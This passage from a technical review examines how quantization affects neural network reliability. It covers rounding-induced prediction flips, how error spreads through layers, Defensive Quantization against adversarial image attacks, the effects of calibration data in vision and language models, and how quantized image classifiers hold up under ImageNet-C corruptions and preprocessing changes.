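An answer changes if the errors in two scores push the second choice above the first. In the example with 512 inputs, each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.47. The errors in the two scores come from different weights, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation σ of 0.47 × √2, or about 0.66. At 8 bits it is 0.036. A sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian, so the probability that rounding overturns a margin m is

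    P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Margin | 4 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5% | 0.06% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 5.2% | 0.04% | about 0 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 21% | 4.7% | about 0 |

Across many comparisons with a margin of 1.0, rounding would overturn about 6.5%. This does not mean that an answer changes on 6.5% of repeated runs, because the weights in a finished network have fixed errors.

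Distribution shift can make the same rounding more harmful. If fog halves the margin from 1.0 to 0.5, the share of answers that 4-bit rounding changes rises from 6.5% to 22%. 8-bit rounding changes almost none at either margin. Accuracy falls by less than these rates because some changes correct wrong answers. The example is consistent with Hu and colleagues' findings in small networks, where shifted data usually increased disagreements between the original and quantized versions, and the inputs that caused them had small margins.

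Margins also determine how many bits a model needs. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a benchmark of bias in quantized language models, uses the same Gaussian formula to derive the minimum number of bits that keeps the flip probability below a chosen level α:

    b ≥ ½ · log₂( κ z² / m² )

Here z is the point that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α, and κ measures how strongly the margin depends on the weights. Halving the margin raises the minimum bit-width by exactly one bit. The pattern in the table is nearly the same, with a margin of 0.5 at 5 bits about as safe as a margin of 1.0 at 4 bits. A model with a single bit-width may therefore be reliable for answers with wide margins and unreliable for others.

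The Gaussian formula relies on many errors contributing similar amounts. If a few inputs are far larger than the rest, the errors in their weights dominate the sum and the approximation gets worse. Ferrara also points out that 1-bit models are well outside the small-noise conditions the theory assumes.

Other researchers have derived bounds that do not assume a Gaussian distribution. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) bounds the probability that a quantized linear classifier disagrees with its original. The bound grows with the square of the step size and shrinks with the square of the margin. For the example at 4 bits, it is 22% at a margin of 1.0 and 87% at 0.5, so it is valid but loose. *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extended this approach to deep networks. Developers can compute its bounds by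 back-propagation, the procedure that provides gradients during training, and estimate the precision a network needs without simulating every bit-width.

### From one layer to the next

A real network has many layers, and each one receives the errors of the layers before it. Zhou and colleagues measured what happens to these errors by running a language model and its quantized copy on the same text. At each layer they divided the squared difference between the two models' activations by the squared size of the original's. This ratio R roughly follows

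    R_next ≈ G · R + Q

where Q is the error that the layer adds itself and G is the factor by which it multiplies the error it inherits. To find Q, they passed the original model's activations through the quantized layer. To find G, they passed the quantized model's activations through the original layer.

The measurements covered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. Inherited error made up most of the total in the early, middle and late layers. In the middle layers of the smaller models, G stayed above 1, so the error kept growing. In the larger models, G was mostly close to 1 or slightly below, apart from a few isolated peaks. The larger models also tended to add less new error at each layer. Putting the measured G and Q into the formula closely reproduced the total error. Since both quantities came from the same models, this checks that the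 formula leaves out nothing important.

Small differences in G matter a great deal in a deep network. If every layer has the same G and Q, the error after L layers is

    R = Q · (1 − G^L) / (1 − G)

With Q = 0.01 and 30 layers, R is 0.10 for G = 0.9, 0.30 for G = 1 and 1.64 for G = 1.1. In the last case the error is larger than the signal. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. At 3 bits, Qwen3-0.6B kept 30.6% of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen3-14B kept 87.9%. At 2 bits both models lost nearly all of their above-chance accuracy, and Qwen3-14B kept 8.4%.

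*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) uses a simpler model in which errors add up from layer to layer, because each transformer layer adds its output to its input. Over 32 layers, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to a standard deviation of 0.057, whereas a constant bias of 0.01 adds up to 0.32. This is why a small bias can be worse than a larger random error. Outliers can create such a bias by distorting the step size. The model leaves out how a layer responds to the error in its input, so it would not predict the growth that Zhou and colleagues measured in small models.

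Adding layers can also increase the total error. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) treats a network as a series of small steps towards an ideal result. With D steps, the distance from the ideal is at most C/D, where C is a constant, plus another constant times D times the rounding error of one step. More steps shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so beyond some depth this upper limit rises. Carrying the part that rounding removes into the next step avoids the problem. An actual network may do better than these upper limits.

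Some quantization methods instead adjust each layer's weights before rounding, to cancel part of the error inherited from earlier layers. For example, if two layers each multiply by a single weight of 1, the input is 1, and each weight's rounding error has a variance of 0.01, the adjustment reduces the output's average squared error from 0.0201 to 0.0101. Guo proves that the adjustment never increases the average squared error in networks without ReLUs or similar functions, provided that the rounding errors behave like dithered ones.

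The guarantee fails with ReLUs, and it can fail even in very simple networks when the rounding errors are fixed. For example, an inherited error of +0.1 and a new error of −0.1 cancel, so removing the inherited error leaves the new one. In Guo's experiments with two language models of 8 billion weights at 4 bits, a half-strength adjustment beat plain rounding in every case. But tuning the strength on one set of texts did not reliably reduce errors on new text.

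### Does rounding remove a disturbance?

Rounding discards small differences, so it might seem to discard faint noise in the input as well. Suppose an activation lies at a random position in a rounding cell of width s, and a disturbance raises it by d, which is less than s. The rounded value changes only if the activation was within d of the cell's upper edge, which has a probability of d/s. In that case it changes by a whole step:

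    change after rounding = 0 with probability 1 − d/s, or s with probability d/s
    mean change           = s · (d/s)  = d
    mean squared change   = s² · (d/s) = ds

Rounding doesn't alter the mean change caused by a disturbance d, but it raises the mean squared change from d² to ds, where s is the step size. With a step size of 1/7 and a disturbance of 0.02, rounding removes the disturbance 86% of the time and increases it to 0.143 the other 14%, which makes the mean squared change about seven times larger.

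The effect on the next layer depends on whether the disturbances add up or cancel. Suppose 512 activations each change by 0.02 and each next-layer weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by about 0.045 without rounding and 0.12 with it. If an attacker chooses the signs to match the weights, the output moves by 1.02 without rounding. With rounding, it still moves by 1.02 on average, give or take 0.11. Rounding therefore adds noise in both cases but does not reduce the attack's average effect.

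When an activation is already at a grid point, rounding removes any disturbance smaller than half a step but enlarges one between half a step and a whole step to a whole step. Zeros are the most common case, since ReLU produces many of them and zero is nearly always a grid point. With a step size of 1/7, for example, a zero that noise raises to 0.02 rounds back to zero. Rounding pixel colours can help for the same reason in pictures that are mostly pure black and white.

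### Defensive Quantization

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) tested image classifiers with quantized activations against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that, according to the model's gradient, most increases its error. Most of the tests used ε = 8/255, which is 8 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

One experiment used 128 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked copies of them with ε from 1/255 to 8/255. It measured the relative difference between the activations of the clean and attacked images after the first layer of a Wide ResNet classifier, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced this difference when ε was small and increased it when ε was above about 3/255.

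This differs from the calculation for randomly placed values, where rounding increases the squared difference for disturbances of every size, and most strongly for the smallest. A likely explanation is that many activations were at or near zero, where rounding removes small disturbances and enlarges those above half a step. The 3/255 threshold comes from one layer of one network at one bit-width, so it would probably be different elsewhere.

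The disturbance also grew as it passed through the layers of another classifier, VGG-16, and grew more at lower bit-widths. An attack that is small in the image can therefore be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding makes it worse. Lin and colleagues explain the growth with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the difference between two inputs. For a chain of L layers,

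    Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L)

If each of 16 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2, the whole network can stretch it by a factor of up to about 18. This is a worst case, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. The factor G that Zhou and colleagues measured is an average for actual errors.

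To limit the growth, Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

    loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the weight matrices W, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, the layer can rotate its input but cannot stretch it. ResNets add a layer's input to its output, which could double a difference between two inputs, so they replaced this sum with a weighted average. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 8/255.

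| Accuracy (%) | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, clean images | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| No penalty, attacked | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| β = 0.0003, attacked | 41.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| β = 0.0006, attacked | 45.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| β = 0.001, attacked | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

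Without the penalty, 5-bit activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on clean images and 9.1 points under attack. VGG-16 lost 25.3 points under attack. With the strongest penalty in the table, the 5-bit model's accuracy under attack rose from 30.2% to 51.8%, and even the 1-bit model classified 95.8% of the clean images correctly.

Lin and colleagues conclude that quantization combined with the penalty makes a model more robust than full precision does. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the penalty itself helps. The penalty raised the full-precision model's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points. At β = 0.001, quantization added another 0.7 to 2.7 points, with no clear trend across bit-widths. At the two weaker penalty settings, only 3 of the 10 quantized models beat full precision.

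The defence did much less against projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that starts from a random nearby point and takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary full-precision model had 1% accuracy and the defended model, with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, had 4%. Combining the defence with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, raised accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50% and accuracy on clean images from 91.6% to 94.0%.

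Lin and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker. The usual test is to attack the model with images made for a different model. If these fool it more often than attacks based on its own gradients, its gradients are probably misleading. They found this pattern when they reproduced an earlier defence based on quantization with a tanh function, which had 71.0% accuracy under attacks using its own gradients and 61.6% under transferred ones. Defensive Quantization did not show the pattern. Without adversarial training, however, it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under transferred PGD attacks at 8/255 from 64% to 50%, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improved robustness to such attacks.

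## Calibration data that differ from the data in use

The step size determines how large rounding errors can be, and developers often choose the step size for activations using a small sample of inputs. If the inputs in use differ from that sample, the step size may be too large or too small for the activations they produce.

### How a fixed range goes wrong

To set a static range, the developer records the activations that the calibration data produce and applies a rule such as smallest-to-largest or least squared error. For a range from m to M and b bits, the step size is

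    s = (M − m) / (2^b − 1)

The developer stores s and the zero-point with the model, and both then stay the same for every input.

Suppose the calibration images produce activations between 0 and 6 in some layer. A 4-bit grid over that range has 16 points spaced 0.4 apart, so rounding changes a value by at most 0.2. If a high-contrast image later produces activations of 7 and 9, clipping reduces both to 6. The difference between them is lost, and the error on the larger one is 3, which is 15 times the largest rounding error.

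A foggy picture might cause the opposite problem, with activations only between 0 and 1.2. Nothing is clipped, but the activations can use only four of the 16 grid points (0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2), so the layer effectively runs at 2 bits. A grid fitted to this picture would have a step size of 0.08 and a rounding error variance 25 times smaller. With an 8-bit grid over the original range, the activations would use 52 of the 256 points, which is nearly 6 bits. Unlike clipping, which is a problem at any bit-width, unused grid points are mainly a problem at low bit-widths.

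A shift can also harm a quantized model without changing the overall range of values. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) describes this problem in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All channels in a layer share one step size, so if fog raises the values in one channel and lowers them in another, the total range may stay the same while both channels are rounded badly. The paper's method restores each channel's mean and spread to their calibration values just before rounding, without changing the quantizer.

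### Ranges computed for each input

A dynamic range avoids the mismatch because the program measures the range on the activations it is about to round. In the example, the high-contrast picture would get a range of 0 to 9 and the foggy one a range of 0 to 1.2. The smaller values in the high-contrast picture would lose a little accuracy, because they would round in steps of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The larger drawback of dynamic ranges is that they need more memory. With a static range, the program can compute one output value, round it and move on to the next. With a dynamic range, it has to keep the layer's whole output at high precision until it has found the smallest and largest values. An output with 56 × 56 positions and 64 channels has about 200,000 numbers, which take up 803 kilobytes at 32 bits and 201 at 8 bits. Dynamic ranges can therefore be impractical on small chips, and *Neural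 Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, notes that static ranges are widely used because they are simple and efficient.

Santini, Paissan and Farella (2025), in *A probabilistic framework for dynamic quantization*, compared the two approaches at 8 bits. They set the static ranges from the smallest and largest activations on 16 training images, then tested the models on clean images and on images with a randomly chosen corruption, such as white noise, blur or a colour shift. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with their own method in the "estimated" rows.

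| Range for activations | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (FP32) | 80.9 | 49.6 |
| Dynamic, per channel | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Dynamic, per tensor | 79.2 | 48.3 |
| Estimated, per channel | 78.0 | 49.2 |
| Estimated, per tensor | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| Static, per tensor | 78.0 | 45.8 |
| Static, per channel | 71.2 | 38.8 |

Static per-tensor ranges lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images and 3.8 on corrupted ones, so the corruptions made the mismatch slightly more harmful. For MobileNetV2, the same ranges lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively, so the corruptions did no extra harm.

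The largest loss, 9.6 points for static per-channel ranges, was already present on clean images. Each channel's range came from far fewer values than a shared range would, and 16 images probably missed many of the extremes. A static range can therefore fail on ordinary data if the calibration sample is too small. Setting ranges from the smallest and largest values in only 16 images is also a weak baseline, so a better static setup would probably have narrowed the gap to dynamic ranges.

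Santini and colleagues' own method estimates the range before the layer runs. It treats the layer's weights as random draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For inputs x_i, the outputs should then have

    mean = μ · Σ x_i        variance = σ² · Σ x_i²

The range runs from one fixed number of standard deviations below this mean to another above it, and the calibration data determine both numbers. If a brighter picture doubles every input, the estimated range doubles too. The program never has to store the full output at high precision, but it needs extra computation. In a convolution, the estimate takes about as many operations as the layer itself, unless the program computes it at only some positions in the image. Cutting this work by a factor of 1,024 lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the per-tensor version and by almost nothing in the per-channel version.

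### Stable averages and unstable classes

Static ranges also depend on which images are in the calibration sample. Yuan and colleagues tested this on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the object detector YOLOv5 for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They quantized each model 50 times, calibrating with a different random sample of training images each time, and measured both the average accuracy and the accuracy on single classes.

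With 32 calibration images, MobileNetV2 at 6 bits averaged 70.2% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points across the 50 runs. Accuracy on the ten classes listed separately varied more, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 2.6 points. Using 1,024 images instead of 32 did not make accuracy on individual classes noticeably more stable.

Averaging explains most of this contrast. If 1,000 classes each moved up or down independently by about 1.8 points, their average would move by 1.8/√1000, or 0.06 points, which is what Yuan and colleagues measured. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that the individual classes are stable. For a single ImageNet class, 1.8 points is only about one photograph, so CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, gives firmer evidence. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 at 4 bits had a standard deviation of 0.30 points for the average and 0.4 to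 1.0 for the classes.

Lowering the bit-width changed per-class accuracy more than changing the calibration sample did. Between 8 and 6 bits, MobileNetV2's average accuracy fell by 1.8 points, but accuracy on one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6% and on another rose from 62.0% to 65.7%.

Yuan and colleagues also tested flawed calibration data. When they replaced between 1% and 50% of the images with random noise, average accuracy fell as the share of noise grew, and many individual classes changed much more than the average. One CIFAR-10 class lost a lot of accuracy, while two others hardly changed. When they drew half of the images from a single class, the average again changed only slightly, but the accuracy of one ImageNet class fell considerably. Oversampling a class did not reliably help that class. This makes sense because the extra images only change the ranges and don't teach the network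 anything new about the class.

The rule for choosing the range can matter more than the calibration sample. For ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, the squared-error rule gave an average accuracy of 87.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The smallest-to-largest rule gave 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and accuracy on one class fell to 27.3%. A single outlier can change the range this rule chooses, so its result depends heavily on which images are in the sample.

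Yuan and colleagues report that the object detector lost much more precision on large objects than on small and medium ones. Their introduction gives small objects as an example of a group that loses a lot, but the statement about large objects is probably correct because it accompanies the measurements. Detectors also usually score highest on large objects, which leaves more precision to lose.

Yuan and colleagues then compared a simple step-size search with three methods that tune roundings or step sizes by gradient descent: AdaRound, BRECQ (which tunes a block of layers at a time) and QDrop (which randomly leaves out some of the quantization while tuning). On MobileNetV2 at 6 bits, the gradient-based methods raised average accuracy from 70.2% to about 72%. However, accuracy on one class fell from 70.6% to between 67.2% and 69.2%, and its standard deviation at least doubled. They conclude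 that gradient-based methods may be less reliable despite their better averages.

The reported results support this only weakly. Across the ten ImageNet classes, the mean standard deviation was 1.7 points with the simple search and 1.7 to 1.9 with the gradient-based methods. On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy rose from 76.4% to between 78.8% and 81.8%. The gradient-based methods helped some classes far more than others and harmed a few, but did not lower worst-class accuracy in these tests.

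### Calibrating on the wrong pictures

Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization*, conclude that such methods are robust to the choice of calibration images. They tuned AdaRound and BRECQ on 1,024 images from several sources and tested the results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Weights had 4 bits; activations had 4 bits in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT, and 8 bits in MobileNetV2. The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight runs.

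| Method and network | Training photos | Hard photos | Out-of-distribution photos | Handwritten digits | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRound, ResNet-50 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| AdaRound, MobileNetV2 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| AdaRound, ViT | 31.3 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 30.0 |
| BRECQ, ResNet-50 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| BRECQ, MobileNetV2 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 22.1 | 18.1 |
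| BRECQ, ViT | 58.0 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 56.4 |

The hard photos are natural images that many classifiers get wrong. Calibrating on hard or out-of-distribution photos instead of training photos raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 points for the two convolutional networks but lowered it by 3.7 to 4.9 points for ViT. Handwritten digits worked poorly for every network, as did white noise for the convolutional ones. The claim of robustness therefore holds for convolutional networks calibrated on natural photographs, and less well for ViT. Using more bits for the activations also helps. Yvinec and colleagues found that AdaRound on a ResNet lost only 1.2 points with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

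These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, who also found that the average changed little. Yvinec and colleagues report only averages over 1,000 classes, which can hide gains and losses of several points in single classes. Both studies used ordinary test images and varied only the calibration data, so neither covers the most common mismatch in practice, where the calibration data are ordinary and the inputs in use are not.

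### Language models

Developers often quantize only a language model's weights, so there is no activation range for an unusual input to exceed. Calibration text can still matter, because methods such as GPTQ use it to make rounding errors offset one another.

Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal in the calibration text, and rounding lowers the first weight by 0.1. GPTQ can cancel the error by raising the second weight by 0.1. But if the inputs in use are 1 and −1, the error is −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.2, twice the −0.1 it would have been without the adjustment.

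*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that the domain of the calibration text affected GPTQ on reasoning models but not the other methods tested. Those methods use the text only to compute step sizes or find channels with outliers.

In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) found a similar difference between methods when they changed the language of the text. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4-bit weights and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in ten languages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A value of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

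With GPTQ, average perplexity was 21.6 after calibration on English, 24.9 on Swahili and 18.1 on an equal mix of ten languages. Plain rounding, which uses no calibration text, gave 19.6, so calibrating on English was worse than not calibrating. With AWQ, the average stayed between 14.5 and 15.0 for every calibration text. Chimoto and colleagues found that the same channels had the largest activations in every language, so AWQ protected mostly the same weights each time.

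The averages can be misleading because isiXhosa strongly affects them. Its perplexity was about ten times that of English, and it alone accounts for a third of GPTQ's gain from the ten-language mix. English perplexity hardly changed, from 8.3 to 8.2. AWQ's average perplexity was also lower than the unquantized model's 15.8. Rounding would not normally improve a model this much, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

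With GPTQ, calibrating on Swahili gave worse results than calibrating on English even on Swahili text (perplexity 9.6 versus 8.7). The Swahili sample may have given GPTQ poor statistics for its corrections. Chimoto and colleagues suggest instead that activations in use exceeded the calibration range and were clipped, but this is unlikely because only the weights were quantized and the activations stayed at 16 bits.

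Task accuracy changed less. On a multilingual version of MMLU, GPTQ scored 48.9% after English calibration, 50.2% after the ten-language mix and 44.3% after Swahili, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The loss with Swahili is probably real, but the gain with the mix could be due to chance.

Perplexity probably exaggerates the benefit of well-matched calibration text. *LoopQuant* (2026), which quantizes language models that run the same layers several times, compared calibration on WikiText2 (encyclopedia articles) with calibration on C4 (web pages). Calibrating on C4 lowered perplexity on C4 from 14.00 to 11.86 for one model and from 12.24 to 10.15 for another. Average task accuracy changed only moderately and was slightly higher with WikiText2.

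The choice of calibration text matters more at very low bit-widths. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) compared purely generic text with a mixture of 128 generic documents and 80 from the training sets of multiple-choice benchmarks. The comparison covered six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and ten tasks, with four random samples per setting. At 4 bits, the mixture changed average accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.01 points, depending on the method. At 2 bits, it raised the accuracy of SignRound V2, which tunes rounding and step sizes over repeated gradient steps, from 53.7% to 55.5%. The full-precision models averaged 64.3%.

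The gains were mostly on the kinds of task that appeared in the calibration text. In five of the models, SignRound V2 gained 3.9 points on three of the tasks that had supplied calibration documents and 0.2 on five that had not. Llama-2-7B gained 5.1 points on the first group and lost 1.2 on the second. When Jiang and colleagues marked wrong answers as correct in the calibration documents, 90% of the average gain remained, so most of the gain did not depend on correct answers. The calibration mixture may have helped because it produced activations similar to those on the tests. But the calibration files also contained some text that matched test questions, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed.

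The length of the calibration text can also matter. *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) argues that passages of one fixed length misrepresent inputs of varying length, and proposes mixing lengths. *Block-GTQ* (2026) tested lengths from 64 to 2,048 tokens when compressing the key-value cache, the stored activations that a language model reuses as it writes. It measured how well the model found facts hidden in long texts. With 2 bits per value, the score was 97.4% after calibration on 2,048 tokens, 94.1% on 256 and 95.7% on 64, so longer text did not always help. With 3 bits, every tested length scored within about a point of the 98.4% for 2,048 tokens. Calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText2 lowered the score by 2.8 points at 2 bits and 0.2 at 3 bits.

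## Image classifiers under noise, blur, weather and preprocessing changes

A classifier in a phone or a car receives dark, blurred and compressed pictures, and the software that loads them may differ from the software used in training. In tests of convolutional networks, 8-bit versions usually lost little extra accuracy on such pictures, while 2-bit versions lost a lot. It is less clear how much of the small loss comes from rounding, because many of the quantized networks also received more training than the originals.

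### The standard tests

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (a small random change to every pixel), shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in low light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

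Testing a model on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with 15 corruptions at five severities each takes 3.75 million predictions. Software adds the corruptions to clean photographs, so every corrupted picture has a known label and a clean original. However, artificial fog may not affect a model the way real fog does.

Preprocessing changes usually alter an image much less than noise, blur or weather. A JPEG file stores a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and software libraries use slightly different arithmetic to turn these back into pixels. The resizing step that follows also gives different pixels depending on the method. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single old pixel, which leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

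*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) introduced ImageNet-S, which tests classifiers with three image decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and several resizing methods. It varies either the decoder or the resizing method and keeps the other at Pillow's default. *RobustART* used a version with seven resizing methods, resizing each image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 × 224.

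Switching between ordinary image decoders barely changes accuracy. In *SysNoise* (2023), a ResNet-50 had 76.430% accuracy when Pillow decoded both the training and test images, and 76.426% when OpenCV decoded one of the two sets. Using Pillow for one set and a neural-network decoder for the other lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points.

### RobustMQ

Xiao and colleagues built RobustMQ from the convolutional networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M. They quantized the weights and activations of each to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with DoReFa, PACT and LSQ. They fine-tuned all versions of a network from the same FP32 model on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training succeeded for 11 models at each of 4, 6 and 8 bits, and for three at 2 bits.

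The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of ResNet-18 with DoReFa.

| Test images | FP32 | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.06 | 71.51 | 71.15 | 70.60 | 62.31 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 32.78 | 31.70 | 31.79 | 30.88 | 23.30 |
| Impulse noise | 19.76 | 17.88 | 18.70 | 16.94 | 9.26 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 21.88 | 20.70 | 20.78 | 20.70 | 16.49 |
| Defocus blur | 28.34 | 25.96 | 25.89 | 24.68 | 17.28 |
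| Brightness | 60.05 | 60.20 | 60.10 | 59.41 | 50.16 |

Ten of the eleven 8-bit models were more accurate than their FP32 originals on clean images, but all eleven were less accurate on corrupted ones, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. In one network, accuracy rose by 0.45 points on clean images and fell by 1.08 points on corrupted ones. At lower precision, accuracy on corrupted images fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points at 6 bits, 0.9 to 3.5 at 4 bits and 6.4 to 10.7 at 2 bits.

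ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy on corrupted images, falling from 40.37% in FP32 to between 39.60% and 40.06% at 8 bits, and to 29.64% at 2 bits with LSQ. Its clean accuracy fell from 76.63% to 69.83% at 2 bits.

Xiao and colleagues write that 2-bit models lose far more under corruption than on clean images, but this depends on the measure. The 2-bit ResNet-18 in the table lost 8.75 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and 9.48 on corrupted ones, so it made about as many extra errors per 100 images in both cases. As a share of the FP32 model's accuracy, the loss was 12% on clean images and 29% on corrupted ones, because the FP32 model was much less accurate on corrupted images.

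With about the same amount of memory, the larger network at lower precision was more accurate on corrupted images at 4 bits but not at 2. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights and ResNet-50 about 25.6 million, so if every weight has the stated bit-width, ResNet-50 at 4 bits (12.8 megabytes) is nearly the same size as ResNet-18 at 8 bits (11.7 megabytes). With LSQ, the 4-bit ResNet-50 had 39.48% accuracy on corrupted images and the 8-bit ResNet-18 had 31.70%. At half those sizes, the 2-bit ResNet-50 had 29.64% and the 4-bit ResNet-18 had 30.95%, and ResNet-18 was also slightly more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50 needs more than twice as many multiplications per image.

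### Which corruptions do most harm

Impulse noise did the most damage to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and RegNetX-600M, while frosted-glass blur did the most damage to MobileNetV2. Brightness did the least damage to all four. Averaged over the quantized versions of ResNet-18, the relative drop was 76% for impulse noise and 16% for brightness. The FP32 model had similar drops of 72% and 15%, so this ranking is mostly due to the corruptions rather than quantization.

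The corruptions that cause the most extra loss from quantization differ from those that most harm the FP32 model. For the 8-bit ResNet-18 in the table, quantization added the most loss under defocus blur (2.4 points), zoom blur (2.1), impulse noise (1.9) and pixelation (1.9). It added 0.2 points or less under each of Gaussian noise, frost and JPEG compression, although Gaussian noise is one of the most harmful corruptions for the FP32 model.

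Rounding may not be the main cause of the 8-bit loss. An 8-bit step is about a quarter the size of a 6-bit step, so a loss due to rounding should be much smaller at 8 bits. But ResNet-18 with DoReFa lost 0.99 points at 6 bits and 1.08 at 8. The extra training on clean images could explain both the slightly higher clean accuracy and the slightly lower accuracy on corrupted images, if it fitted the networks more closely to clean images. A full-precision model with the same extra training would show whether this is the cause, but RobustMQ does not include one.

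RobustMQ also tested adversarial inputs, where the order was reversed and models with fewer bits withstood weak attacks better.

### Stability from frame to frame

Xiao and colleagues also ran the models on Hendrycks and Dietterich's image sequences and measured flip probability, the share of steps at which the prediction changes. The table shows results for ResNet-18 quantized with DoReFa on three of the ten sequence types, and the average over all ten.

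| Sequence | FP32 | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.105 | 0.233 |
| Zoom blur | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Shot noise | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.223 | 0.335 |
| Average of ten kinds | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.283 |

Over a 31-frame sequence, the FP32 model changes its prediction about 3 times on average, and the 2-bit model changes its prediction 8 to 9 times. The value for ResNet-50 rose from 0.072 in FP32 to 0.079–0.082 at 8 bits and 0.207 at 2 bits.

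Stability gets worse sooner than accuracy does. At 4 bits, the ResNet-18 in the table lost only half a point of clean accuracy and 1.9 points under corruption, but its predictions changed 55% more often, and with PACT they changed 86% more often. This matters for video, where a label that flickers between two categories can be a problem even if average accuracy is acceptable.

Flip probability increased much more for gentle changes than for noise. At 4 bits, it roughly tripled for brightness and zoom blur but rose by only 8% for shot noise. This fits the earlier calculation for randomly placed activations, in which rounding magnifies small disturbances most. Neighbouring frames of a slowly brightening picture differ very little, and without rounding the network would barely respond to the change.

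### Decoders and resizing

Xiao and colleagues tested preprocessing changes using three decoders and 11 combinations of library and resizing method, 14 settings in all. The choice of decoder made almost no difference. Each ResNet-18 model's accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points across the three decoders, even at 2 bits.

Resizing mattered more, as the accuracy of ResNet-18 with DoReFa shows. The last row gives the standard deviation over all 14 settings.

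| Resizing method | FP32 | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 70.21 | 70.88 | 69.88 | 61.14 |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 70.82 | 69.67 | 69.01 | 59.79 |
| Pillow, nearest-neighbour | 69.15 | 65.88 | 65.03 | 54.77 |
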